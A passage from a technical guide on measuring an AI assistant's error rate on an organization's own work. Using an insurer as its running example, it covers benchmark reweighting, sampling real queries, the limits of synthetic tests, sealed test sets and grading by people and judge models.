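effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For a vendor test with 1,000 questions, the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.39 + 150 × 5.44 + 50 × 9, or about 1,579. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,579, or about 633, so the insurer loses more than a third of the test's precision by reweighting it.

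The formula somewhat overstates the effective sample size here because it treats all answers as equally variable, while wrong answers are more common in the strata with the largest weights. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 0.96 points, compared with 0.83 for 633 equally weighted questions, so the test is as precise as about 470 equally weighted questions. The effective sample size can fall much further if an important stratum is rare in the benchmark. If the vendor had tested only 5 disputed exclusions and 45 additional routine questions, each disputed exclusion would have a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to about 178.

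If the questions don't fall into convenient groups, the insurer could train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to guess whether a question came from the vendor's test or from its own records. If both sets are the same size and the classifier gives a vendor question a probability p of coming from the insurer, the importance weight is p/(1 − p). A question with p = 0.5 has a weight of 1, but one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 99, so a few questions can determine the result. The shared mix that Cai and colleagues use avoids this problem because it weights each vendor question in proportion to p, which cannot exceed 1. However, the resulting estimate describes only the kinds of question that both sets have in common.

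Reweighting can also change which system looks best. A rival assistant might have error rates of 3% on routine questions, 6% on claim calculations and 4% on disputed exclusions. It would make more errors than the insurer's candidate on the vendor's mix (3.5% against 3.0%) but fewer on the insurer's mix (4.2% against 4.6%). Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes calculating the smallest change in the mix that would erase a system's lead. In this example, moving about 7% of all queries from routine questions to disputed exclusions would erase the candidate's lead on the vendor's mix.

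For leading systems, though, chance may be a bigger obstacle to comparison than the task mix. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and counted a difference only if it was at least 2 points and statistically distinguishable from zero. Of these pairs, 39 had no clear winner, 5 had the same winner across task mixes, and only one had a result that depended on the mix.

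### Rare outcomes and false alarms

The insurer's fraud flag shows how much a change in prevalence can matter. Suppose it detects 60% of fraudulent claims and has a specificity of 94%, meaning that it leaves 94% of honest claims alone. If the insurer applies it to 10,000 claims, the results depend on how common fraud is:

| | 7% of claims fraudulent | 2% of claims fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims it flags | 420 | 120 |
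| Fraudulent claims it misses | 280 | 80 |
| Honest claims it flags | 558 | 588 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 43% | 17% |
| Overall error rate | 8.4% | 6.7% |

With p for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and s for the specificity, the share of correct flags is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)(1 − s))

The tool recognizes fraud equally well in both columns. When fraud is rarer, there are fewer fraudulent claims to find and slightly more honest ones to flag by mistake, so the share of correct flags falls from 43% to 17%. The same effect explains much of the difference in correct sepsis alerts between hospitals. An insurer that planned its investigations around the vendor's 43% would find its staff spending five-sixths of their time on honest customers.

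The overall error rate falls from 8.4% to 6.7%, even though the flags have become less useful. It would fall further, to 2%, if the tool never flagged anything. In *Position* (2026), Jo and Wilson give the similar example of a test for a rare disease, where accuracy can be misleading because nearly everyone is healthy. For rare outcomes, the insurer should therefore ask the vendor for the detection rate and the specificity, and put its own prevalence into the formula.

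That calculation assumes that both rates stay the same from place to place. If the insurer's fraudsters use methods that were absent from the vendor's test, the detection rate will be lower, and the insurer cannot learn this from the prevalence.

### Uneven knowledge and uneven difficulty

Even a benchmark that covers every topic can give the wrong weight to a system's weak areas. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that benchmarks spread evenly over topics tend to make systems look more reliable than users find them. "Jagged" means that a system can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar.

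Gans models all possible tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The system has the right answers at points scattered at random along the line. Between these points, the right answer varies as a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and the system makes the best estimate from the nearest known answer on each side. Its average squared error within a gap is proportional to the gap's length. Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, so a long gap contains more of them than a short one.

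Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way on the long span. The average span length they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A benchmark with one question for each gap is like the 5-meter average, because it counts short and long gaps equally. In general,

average error for users = average error on the benchmark × (1 + CV²)

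where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. For points scattered completely at random, CV is 1 and users meet twice the error that the benchmark measures. More knowledge of the same random kind would shorten all the gaps and reduce both errors, but users would still meet twice as much.

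The factor of two depends heavily on the assumption that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. The insurer's queries don't, because half of them are routine questions, where the assistant does best. If the assistant had its true local error rate on each of the three kinds of query, a benchmark that weighted them equally would give an error rate of 13.3%, compared with the 8.3% that the insurer's customers encounter. Gans also measures squared error rather than the share of wrong answers, and derives the factor from theory without testing it on real benchmarks.

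The argument may still apply within disputed exclusions. A test with one question per clause would underestimate the error rate if a few ambiguous clauses caused most of the disputes. Gans suggests either sampling tasks the way users encounter them or multiplying the benchmark error by an estimate of the factor. The insurer can sample tasks this way from its own records. To estimate the factor, it would need to know where the gaps in the assistant's knowledge are, which is largely what it is trying to find out.

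The difficulty of benchmark questions creates a similar problem. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) place every question of 25 popular benchmarks on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). They estimate a question's difficulty from which models solve it, accounting for how capable each model is. This gives each benchmark a distribution of difficulty, which they can compare with the distribution that matters to the user.

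Their measure of mismatch is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to agree. They prove that, when the benchmark compares two models, the mismatch can distort the difference between their scores by at most

L × mismatch

where L is the fastest rate at which that difference changes with difficulty. The same reasoning works for a single system's error rate. If the error rate rises steadily from 0% on the easiest questions to 40% on the hardest, a mismatch of 0.10 can move the overall figure by up to 4 points, which is more than the vendor's entire published error.

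Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more. ScienceQA had the largest mismatch, 0.178, even though it also had the most questions, 4,241. Eight benchmarks had a gap, a stretch of the scale with no questions, at least 0.10 wide. In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the largest gap was 0.165. Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can completely miss an improvement confined to such a gap, however many times someone repeats the test. By the same logic, it can miss a weakness there.

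These mismatches measure distance from an even spread of difficulty, which Sun and colleagues defend as the neutral choice when the intended use is unknown. An organization's queries are unlikely to be evenly spread, so a benchmark with a high mismatch could happen to suit it well. To find out, the organization would have to place its queries on the difficulty scale by having several models answer them and grading the results. With graded answers from the system it wants to use, it could estimate the local error rate directly.

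### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting fails most obviously when the benchmark lacks a category. If the vendor had tested no disputed exclusions, the insurer would have no error rate to apply to the 15% of its queries that involve them. In Huang's terms, the overall rate is not identified, meaning that the data are compatible with many values. Huang proposes either reporting that the comparison lacks support or limiting the claim to the categories the data cover. The insurer could say that the vendor's results imply an error rate of about 3.6% for the other 85% of its queries. It could say only that the rate for the whole workload lies between 3.1% and 18.1%, depending on whether the assistant gets every disputed exclusion right or every one wrong. Even this range assumes that the vendor's other two error rates hold for the insurer's queries.

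Contamination is harder to notice because the contaminated questions look like valid test data. Suppose half of the vendor's questions about disputed exclusions had appeared in the model's training data, and the assistant answered all of those correctly. If its reported error rate on disputed exclusions was 10%, its error rate on the questions it had not seen was 20%. The reweighted total should then have been 6.1% instead of 4.6%. Reweighting makes the underestimate larger here because it triples the weight of the contaminated questions.

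The weights also cannot correct errors caused by a different setup. Jo and Wilson describe a model's performance on a question as the sum of its underlying ability, a random error, and systematic effects of the wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context, including the system prompt. The random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but the systematic effects may not. Benchmark questions usually have one wording each and come from the same writers or process, so their wording may give the model the same advantage on all of them. Customers who write in fragments, or who complain for three paragraphs before asking anything, may get worse answers to essentially the same question. The insurer could treat writing style as another stratum, but only if the vendor's test included some messages like these.

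Differences in the prompt and the document store are even harder to correct for. If the vendor tested the assistant with a tidy set of sample policies, and the insurer connects it to twenty years of policy documents with overlapping amendments, every stratum's error rate may change. The insurer can't correct for this by reweighting the vendor's results, because none of them come from that configuration.

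## Drawing a sample from the organization's own work

To test the assistant, the insurer needs a list of its own queries from which to draw a sample. Statisticians call this list a sampling frame. A query missing from the list can't be selected, and a query listed twice is twice as likely to be selected.

Suppose the insurer received 120,000 queries last year by chat, email and phone. It merges the three logs into one list, deletes staff tests and spam, numbers the rows, and uses a random number generator to pick 400. Each query has the same 1-in-300 chance of being picked. The insurer should save the list and the generator's starting value (the seed) so someone else can repeat the draw and confirm nobody swapped out awkward queries.

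Some of the chosen queries will be hard to grade, perhaps because an attachment is missing. Replacing them with easier ones would bring back the bias that random selection removes. If the experts can grade only 360 of the 400 answers and find 30 wrong, the error rate among graded answers is 8.3%. The rate for the full 400 could be from 7.5% to 17.5%, depending on how many of the other 40 are wrong.

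### What belongs on the list

The queries on the list should come from a period similar to the one the insurer wants to know about. For a full year's error rate, the list should cover twelve months. For the coming storm season, last year's storm months are probably a better guide than the more recent quiet months.

Repeated queries should stay on the list. Suppose that, in every 1,000 queries, the 500 routine ones are 100 questions asked five times each, and the other 500 are all different. Deleting the repeats would leave 600 queries, with 2 wrong answers to routine questions, 28 to claim calculations and 45 to disputed exclusions. The error rate would appear to be 12.5% instead of 8.3%, because the easiest questions are also the ones repeated most often.

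The list should also include queries that customers gave up on and queries that staff passed to another department, provided the assistant will receive such queries in future. The insurer may miss these if it exports only tickets marked as complete. That mark may also be unreliable. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, describe a support system at a US supercomputing center where a ticket's "complete" flag did not reliably show that anyone had solved the problem, so their software sorts every ticket again from its content.

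Logs also contain personal data, which may limit who can read them. The hamel.dev guide recommends looking first for real records that reviewers are allowed to inspect, then working with experts who already have access, then removing personal details, and using synthetic data only as a last resort. The insurer's claims experts can presumably read claims already. If the insurer instead asks customers for consent, it gets a sample of volunteers. Removing dates and amounts may make a claim calculation impossible to check.

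### Queries, conversations or finished cases

Some queries make sense only as part of a conversation, such as a customer's "and if it was my neighbor's pipe?" For these, the graders and the assistant need the earlier messages too.

The simplest method is to draw individual queries and attach the conversation that led up to each one. The insurer could also draw whole conversations and grade every query in them, which saves reading time but makes the estimate less certain, because errors in the same conversation tend to occur together. Drawing one query from each chosen conversation can bias the estimate, because it underrepresents queries from long conversations. If half of all conversations have one query and half have five, five-sixths of all queries are in the long conversations, but only half of the sample would come from them. The insurer would have to correct for these unequal chances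 of selection.

For an agent that settles claims from start to finish, the whole case is a better unit than the single step, because a case with nine correct steps out of ten can still end in the wrong payment. The list to sample from should contain every case opened in the period, including those still unresolved, since cases that close quickly tend to be easy.

### Why convenient test cases mislead

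Most organizations already have some test cases that they did not draw at random. These are useful for other purposes but tend to give the wrong error rate.

| Source | Usual effect on the estimated error rate | Good for |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and thumbs-down votes | Too high | Finding failures to fix |
| Demonstration questions | Too low | Checking that basic functions still work after a change |
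| Questions written by staff | Too low if polished, too high if meant to break the system | Testing rare but serious cases |
| Synthetic queries | Often too low | Covering topics with little traffic, and early testing |

Complaints only report problems, so they cannot give an error rate. Votes can be positive or negative, but few users vote, and those who do are unusual. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco simulated voters on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had already scored the answers. The share of positive votes differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points.

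The insurer cannot work out its error rate from the votes alone. Suppose 10% of customers who get a wrong answer vote it down, and 2% of those who get a right answer vote it up. Every 1,000 answers will then get about 8 votes down and 18 up, so 31% of votes are negative while 8.3% of answers are wrong. An error rate of 20% would produce the same votes if about 4% of wrong answers and 2.3% of right ones attracted a vote. Morandi and Viswanathan add assumptions about how often people vote, which brings their estimates within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true rate. This is a large improvement, but it is still too imprecise for an insurer trying to tell 3% from 8%.

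Votes are sometimes mostly positive. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a public tool that comments on research papers. Only 690 of the 27,587 comments shown to users received a vote, and 59% of those votes were positive. Customers may also vote for a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, which is a particular danger with disputed exclusions.

Demonstration questions, by contrast, usually understate the error rate, because someone picked them for the good answers they produce. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for Adobe's Summit conference. Reviewers kept a suggested question only if the assistant answered it well. That is sensible for suggestions that appear as a user types, but an error rate measured on them would be close to zero by design.

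Staff who write test questions know the right terms and include the necessary details. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that a set of only polished expert questions will miss important failures, and recommends keeping real users' messages nearly unedited. It adds expert questions for situations that real messages rarely cover. The insurer could do the same, as long as it reports the added questions separately from its random sample.

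### Synthetic queries and simulated users

A language model can write thousands of test questions from an organization's documents in an afternoon. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 such questions with 322 that students had wanted to ask about their faculty in Warsaw. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8 (one was "Timetable?"). Three versions of the search system put the right page among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the real ones. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the real questions, matching the best of the three versions.

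More synthetic questions would not have helped, because the gap remained when Kucia and Gawlik cut the synthetic set to the size of the real one. They could score only the 165 real questions that had a single source page. The other 49% needed live or personal information, or were too vague. The synthetic set had no such questions, because the model had written each one from a document that contained the answer. A local error rate has to include them, since the insurer's customers will also ask "am I covered?" without saying which policy they have.

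Synthetic queries can also make a system look worse than it is. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, where real users type short phrases such as "human anatomy". With synthetic queries, over 90% of searches appeared to need a language model to rewrite or expand the query first. With real queries, a search without a language model found sources 72.2% of the time, so only 27.8% needed the extra step.

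To test an agent on conversations, developers often have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer service tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, gave more information at once and rarely complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs. The people were playing assigned roles, so 63.6% is not the success rate with real customers either. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

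Synthetic cases are better for finding faults than for counting them. *SenWorld* (2026) generated 717 cases for a smartphone assistant that had already passed a test based on real users, and found eight new failures. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found synthetic questions reliable for adjusting search settings when they resembled human questions in format and difficulty, but unreliable for choosing between language models. In Warsaw, the synthetic questions did not resemble the real ones, and they favored a search method that took up to eight times as long without being more accurate for students.

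Husain (2025), in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, suggests generating queries by combining features, situations and types of user, and basing each query on real records. The insurer might combine a claim calculation, a missing invoice and a first-time customer, then check that the invoice is missing from the test file. It would still have to guess how many such queries to generate, and the error rate would partly depend on that guess.

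### Before the assistant has any users

An organization without logs from an AI system often has records of the same work done by people. The insurer can draw past queries at random and run them through the assistant. This is inexpensive and covers a full year, but customers wrote those messages to staff, and their follow-up questions depended on what staff said. The insurer also has to give the assistant the policy documents in force at the time, or grade its answers by today's policies.

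The insurer can also have the assistant answer each new query while the customer sees only a staff member's reply. This tests the system on current queries and documents without exposing customers to its mistakes. It doesn't show how customers would react to the assistant's answers, and a one-month test would miss any seasonal changes in the queries.

In a limited pilot, some customers use the assistant. The insurer should choose them at random, since volunteers may be more patient or better at phrasing questions. If staff check each answer before it goes out, graders should count the errors in the assistant's original draft. Only a pilot shows how people behave with the assistant, but it is usually short, and early users may be trying the assistant out of curiosity.

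People also change what they ask once they can use the system, and neither replayed queries nor silent running can reveal this. If instant answers encourage customers to send 250 extra routine questions for every 1,000 existing queries, wrong answers rise from 83 to 88, but the error rate falls from 8.3% to 7.0%. If the extra 250 are about disputed exclusions instead, the error rate rises to 12.6%.

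If no comparable work exists, the organization has to collect queries from future users or invent them. Kucia and Gawlik collected their real questions through a survey that 89 students answered. For the Summit assistant, Adobe's staff wrote 10 question templates, and a language model expanded them into more than 17,000 queries. These queries are a good test of whether the assistant handles different wording, but they cover only what the 10 templates asked about.

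### Development sets and sealed sets

The insurer needs graded queries both to improve the assistant before launch and to estimate its error rate, and it should use different queries for each. It can split its sample at random into a development set, which the team may study freely, and a sealed set for the estimate, which nobody working on the assistant sees until the design is final. All queries from one claim should go into the same set, because future customers will bring new claims.

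Reusing a test set makes the estimated error rate too low even if nobody cheats. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on the same 200 queries, and all ten have a true error rate of 8.3%. Some will do better by luck, and if their results were independent, the best would show an error rate of about 5.3% on average. Different prompts tend to fail on the same queries, which reduces the effect, but with a correlation of 0.5 the best would still show about 6.2%. The bias is worse if the team adds an instruction for every error it finds, because the system could then get all 200 queries right without getting better at any others.

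The sealed set gives a fair estimate the first time the insurer uses it. If the team then starts fixing the errors the system made on those queries, the queries become development data, and the insurer needs a new sealed set.

How an organization divides its data can matter even if it never reuses any. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) studies a system that classifies the sentiment of tweets in African languages. The system keeps every label whose estimated probability is above a threshold. If exactly one label remains, the system assigns it; otherwise a person decides. The researchers used labeled examples to set the threshold so that the right label should remain for at least 90% of tweets. If it does, at most 10% of all tweets can get a wrong automatic label.

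This guarantee assumes that the examples used to set the threshold and the tweets that follow are like random draws from the same pool. Vangala and Navya first set a threshold for each language on the official development part of AfriSenti, a public benchmark, and checked it on the official test part. The right label remained for only 79.8% of tweets in Moroccan Arabic, and for 84.8% in both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. When they combined the two parts and split them at random, all three languages reached 90%.

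The official parts evidently differed in some way that the researchers do not identify. A random split makes the two parts alike, but both can still differ from future traffic, so the insurer needs a random split of recent queries from its own customers.

### How Adobe tests its enterprise assistant

Adobe has published an unusually full account of such a program. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tests an assistant for marketers that became generally available in June 2024. The assistant answers questions about Adobe's products from public documentation and questions about a customer's own data from a database.

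Adobe samples real traffic and has people grade the answers. A wrong answer is Severity 0 if it looks right, Severity 1 if it looks wrong and the user cannot get a correct answer by rephrasing, and Severity 2 if it looks wrong but rephrasing can produce a correct answer. Graders answer a series of more objective questions, Adobe derives the severity from their responses, and experts settle disagreements. Adobe aims to keep Severity 0 errors below 5%, but its paper does not report whether the company has reached that goal.

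At first, Adobe could grade every answer. As traffic grew, it began choosing a subset whose questions and answers, represented as numbers, closely matched the whole collection. In tests on answers already graded by people, this method needed 20% to 30% fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. For example, 100 chosen answers did as well as 125 random ones. But the method relies on the numbers capturing what makes answers go wrong, and the usual confidence interval formulas don't apply to a subset chosen this way. An insurer that has to defend its estimate to a regulator might reasonably use random sampling and pay for the extra 25 labels.

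Adobe's product experts also try to make the assistant fail, with a leaderboard to encourage them. They report the errors they find, which helps Adobe trace the causes. But they concentrate on complex questions, so the assistant's failure rate in their tests would be a poor estimate of its rate for ordinary users.

Near the end of each quarter, Adobe grades a new sample of real traffic and divides it into a development set and a smaller holdout set, its version of a sealed set. It adds these to the sets from earlier quarters. Any team can use the development set, but the holdout is only for the final check before a new component launches. In that check, Adobe compares the new version's answers with the current system's to forecast how the launch will change the overall error rate. People may have to regrade answers that change.

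Sharing the sets lets teams compare results over several months, and the quarterly additions help the sets reflect what customers currently ask. Some reuse remains, however, because older queries stay in the holdout. If several teams launch components in a quarter, each decision to launch or revise depends partly on the same queries. An insurer with one assistant and a few releases a year could avoid this by drawing a new sealed set for each release.

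## Grading answers with people and with judge models

Once the insurer has the assistant's answers to its 400 sampled queries, claims experts or a judge model can decide which ones are wrong. Both make mistakes. Even reviewers who are right 97% of the time can noticeably shift the estimated error rate, so the insurer needs to know what mistakes its graders make and how often.

### Turning "wrong" into a rule

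Reviewers usually work from a reference answer, which is an example of a correct response, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A reference answer suits insurance claim calculations, because an expert can work out the payment in advance and the reviewer only has to compare two numbers. The reviewer still needs to know how much the numbers may differ. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested judge models on questions about solar cell research. They accepted single measurements within 1% and medians within 5%, but required counts to be exact. An insurer would probably want payments to be correct to the cent.

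Questions about disputed policy exclusions have many acceptable answers, so a rubric works better than a single reference answer. It might require the answer to cite the relevant clause and reach a conclusion the policy supports. It should also list faults that do not make an answer wrong, such as an abrupt tone.

Some wrong answers do more harm than others. Adobe sorts errors by how easily users can spot them and work around them. An insurer might sort them by consequence, separating an answer that leads a customer to drop a valid claim from one that gets a form's name wrong. Reviewers should decide whether an answer is wrong before they assign it to a class, so that doubts about severity don't affect the error rate. Error classes can also point to causes. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), experts graded comments that language models had written on students' programs.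 Of GPT-4's 123 invalid comments, 83 made incorrect suggestions and 40 referred to code that was not in the program.

Graders need a rule for incomplete answers. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person labeled 330 answers correct, incomplete or incorrect. A judge model matched the person 84% of the time under a lenient rule that accepted "incomplete" alongside "correct", and 69% under a strict rule that did not. The insurer could count an omission as an error if it would change what the customer does or expects to receive. An answer that leaves out the deductible would then be wrong if the customer asked how much the claim will pay, but probably right if the customer only asked whether the policy covers hail.

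*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models tutor engineering students, counted a refusal as an incorrect answer, while *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gave "cannot answer" a separate label. The separate label is more useful to the insurer, because a refusal that passes the customer to staff takes time but misleads nobody. The insurer can then count a refusal as an error only if the assistant had the information it needed. For example, if a customer asks "am I covered?" without naming a policy, "I need to know which policy you have" is a good answer.

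Graders can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge model labeled 43 of 100 responses as refusals, while the majority of human annotators labeled 33. Most of the responses that only the judge labeled as refusals hedged at length and then gave a definite answer. A rule that only the final answer counts would settle such cases.

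### Rules that change during grading

Reviewers tend to revise their grading criteria as they read. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched practitioners grade model outputs and found that people work out the criteria they need partly through the grading itself. They called this criteria drift. The hamel.dev guide, which Shankar co-wrote, therefore recommends reading examples and taking open-ended notes before writing a detailed rubric. It gives the example of a support agent that follows company policy by passing refund requests to a person. A reviewer might realize only after reading several conversations that this process frustrates customers.

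Later projects have also revised their grading rules. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) lists every change its researchers made during the study, including three grading rules for non-answers that they set or corrected while the tests were running. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the makers of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, refined their criteria to suit its automated grader.

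Changing the grading rule halfway through a test can make the result meaningless. Suppose another 4% of the assistant's answers omit the deductible, and the insurer's reviewers start counting this as an error after 200 of the 400 answers. They will find an error rate of about 8.3% in the first half and 12.3% in the second. The average, 10.3%, is not the error rate under either rule. The insurer can avoid most such changes by settling the rule on its development set. If the rule changes during the final test, reviewers have to regrade the earlier answers.

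### Counting patients or predictions

The rule must also define what reviewers count. Epic's second sepsis model gives each hospital patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, so researchers can grade it once per hospital stay or many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both for the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

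The patient-level result used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For other patients, it was the highest score from the whole stay. The prediction-level result used one score for every hour of the stay, the highest from the previous two hours, and compared it with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | One score per stay | Hourly predictions |
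|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level method overstates the model's performance, partly because it ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. The hourly figures are closer to what doctors experience, but they depend on the choice of time window. The results also depend on how the hospital handles alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

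The insurer has a similar choice when the assistant misreads a clause and repeats the mistake in two follow-up answers, because reviewers could count one error or three. The hamel.dev guide suggests noting only the first failure when the aim is to find causes, since later failures often follow from it. For an error rate per query, like the insurer's 8.3%, reviewers have to count all three.

### Two reviewers and a third opinion

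To find out how consistently people apply the rule, the insurer can have two experts grade every answer without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they grade all 400 answers with these results:

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 27 | 10 |
| First reviewer: right | 10 | 353 |

They agree on 380 answers, or 95%. But most answers are right, so two reviewers who flagged answers at random would also agree most of the time. Each reviewer flags 37 answers, or 9.25%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.0925² + 0.9075², or about 83.2%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers cover:

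kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.950 − 0.832) / (1 − 0.832), or about 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Two annotators in the refusal study above also agreed on 95% of responses, but their kappa was 0.89. About a third of those responses were refusals, so chance agreement was only about 55%. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so the insurer should not compare its kappa directly with one from a different kind of test. It can also look at the flagged answers alone. At least one reviewer flagged 47 answers, but both flagged only 27 of them, so the reviewers disagree about many of the answers that determine the error rate.

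Raters probably agree more when they have good reference material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, two raters had the official answers and the relevant documents, and the task did not require legal expertise. They reached a kappa of 0.88. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three experts had the vaguer task of grouping answers that seemed equally good. Their agreement was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

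A third expert can settle the 20 disagreements, preferably without knowing who gave which verdict. This step is called adjudication. In the study of impossible engineering problems, a model, GPT-6 Astra, adjudicated 28 disagreements without being told which model had written each reply or what the study was testing. The insurer would probably want a person to adjudicate disputed exclusions.

Another method is to have a second reviewer try to refute each reported error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used it in *Catching One in Five* to review conversations with a food-ordering assistant, and 85 of 147 suspected problems survived. This removes false reports well, but it cannot recover errors that the first reviewer missed, because the second reviewer only looks at reported problems. Adjudication also misses errors when both reviewers pass the same wrong answer.

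### What reviewers' mistakes do to the error rate

Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of good answers and misses 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 83 are wrong and 917 are right. The reviewer flags about 75 of the wrong answers and about 18 of the right ones, 93 in all, so the reported error rate is 9.3% instead of 8.3%. In general,

reported rate = true rate × (1 − share missed) + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

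The reported rate is too high even though the reviewer misses bad answers five times as often as they flag good ones, because there are eleven times as many good answers to flag. The effect is different for each kind of query:

| Kind of query | True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coverage questions | 2% | 3.8% |
| Claim calculations | 8% | 9.0% |
| Disputed exclusions | 30% | 28.4% |
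| Whole workload | 8.3% | 9.3% |

The reported error rate for routine questions is nearly double the true rate, while the reported rate for disputed exclusions is slightly too low. At these rates of grading mistakes, correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct cancel out only when one answer in six is wrong. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this bias.

Double grading helps if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two such reviewers would produce almost exactly the pattern of agreement in the 400-answer example. If a third reviewer with the same mistake rates settled their disagreements, the reported error rate would fall to about 8.2%. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers shared a misunderstanding, such as an outdated reading of a clause.

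### How a judge model grades

A judge model receives the customer's query, the assistant's answer and grading instructions, often with a reference answer or source documents. It returns a label or score, sometimes with a short explanation. For example, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used a method that sends the query, the answer and the reference to a judge twice, in different orders. Each time, the judge returns 0 for no match with the reference, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. The method then divides both scores by 4 and averages them.

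The insurer can estimate an error rate by asking the judge model to grade each answer "right", "wrong" or "no answer". It should give the judge the same grading rule it gives its reviewers, including the rule for omissions, and leave out the name of the system that wrote the answer. It should also keep the judge and its instructions fixed during a test, since Messing showed that changing either can change the grades.

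A judge model can only sort errors into the categories its instructions give it. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering assistant with a built-in judge that graded whether the assistant understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. Reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them fit none of these categories, including cart mistakes and mishandled allergies. The judge's notes described a defect in the cart or the order confirmation in 114 of 220 test conversations, and in 113 of those the judge recorded it under brand voice.

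Those notes had no effect because the pass/fail check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In one batch where reviewers found nine recurring problems, it caught two. Adding more categories and making the check use the judge's scores might have fixed this, but a stronger model would not have.

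### Grading with and without an answer key

Current models can grade very accurately when they have the right answer. Han and colleagues tested this with 755 questions whose answers they had calculated from a database of 45,441 solar cell records. Six versions of a question-answering system produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded them under three conditions:

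| What the judge received | Kappa with the true grades | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy the judge reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.98 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Retrieved passages and database queries | 0.58 | 33.2% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| Question and answer only | 0.56 | 30.7% | 11.1% | 23.0% |

The source passages hardly helped, because there were at most eight of them, too few to confirm a median taken from hundreds of papers. The second row also shows that a judge can get the total nearly right while misgrading individual answers. The reported accuracy of 20.8% is almost exactly right only because the judge rejected about as many right answers as it accepted wrong ones. With the same two error rates, it would report about 38% for a system that was 50% accurate.

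The mistake rates also varied between systems. For the version that could query the database, the judge accepted 46.6% of wrong answers when it was given only the question and answer, and it estimated accuracy at 66.4% instead of 52.6%. In the insurer's case, a precise but wrong claim payment might also get past a judge because nothing in the text shows that the number is wrong.

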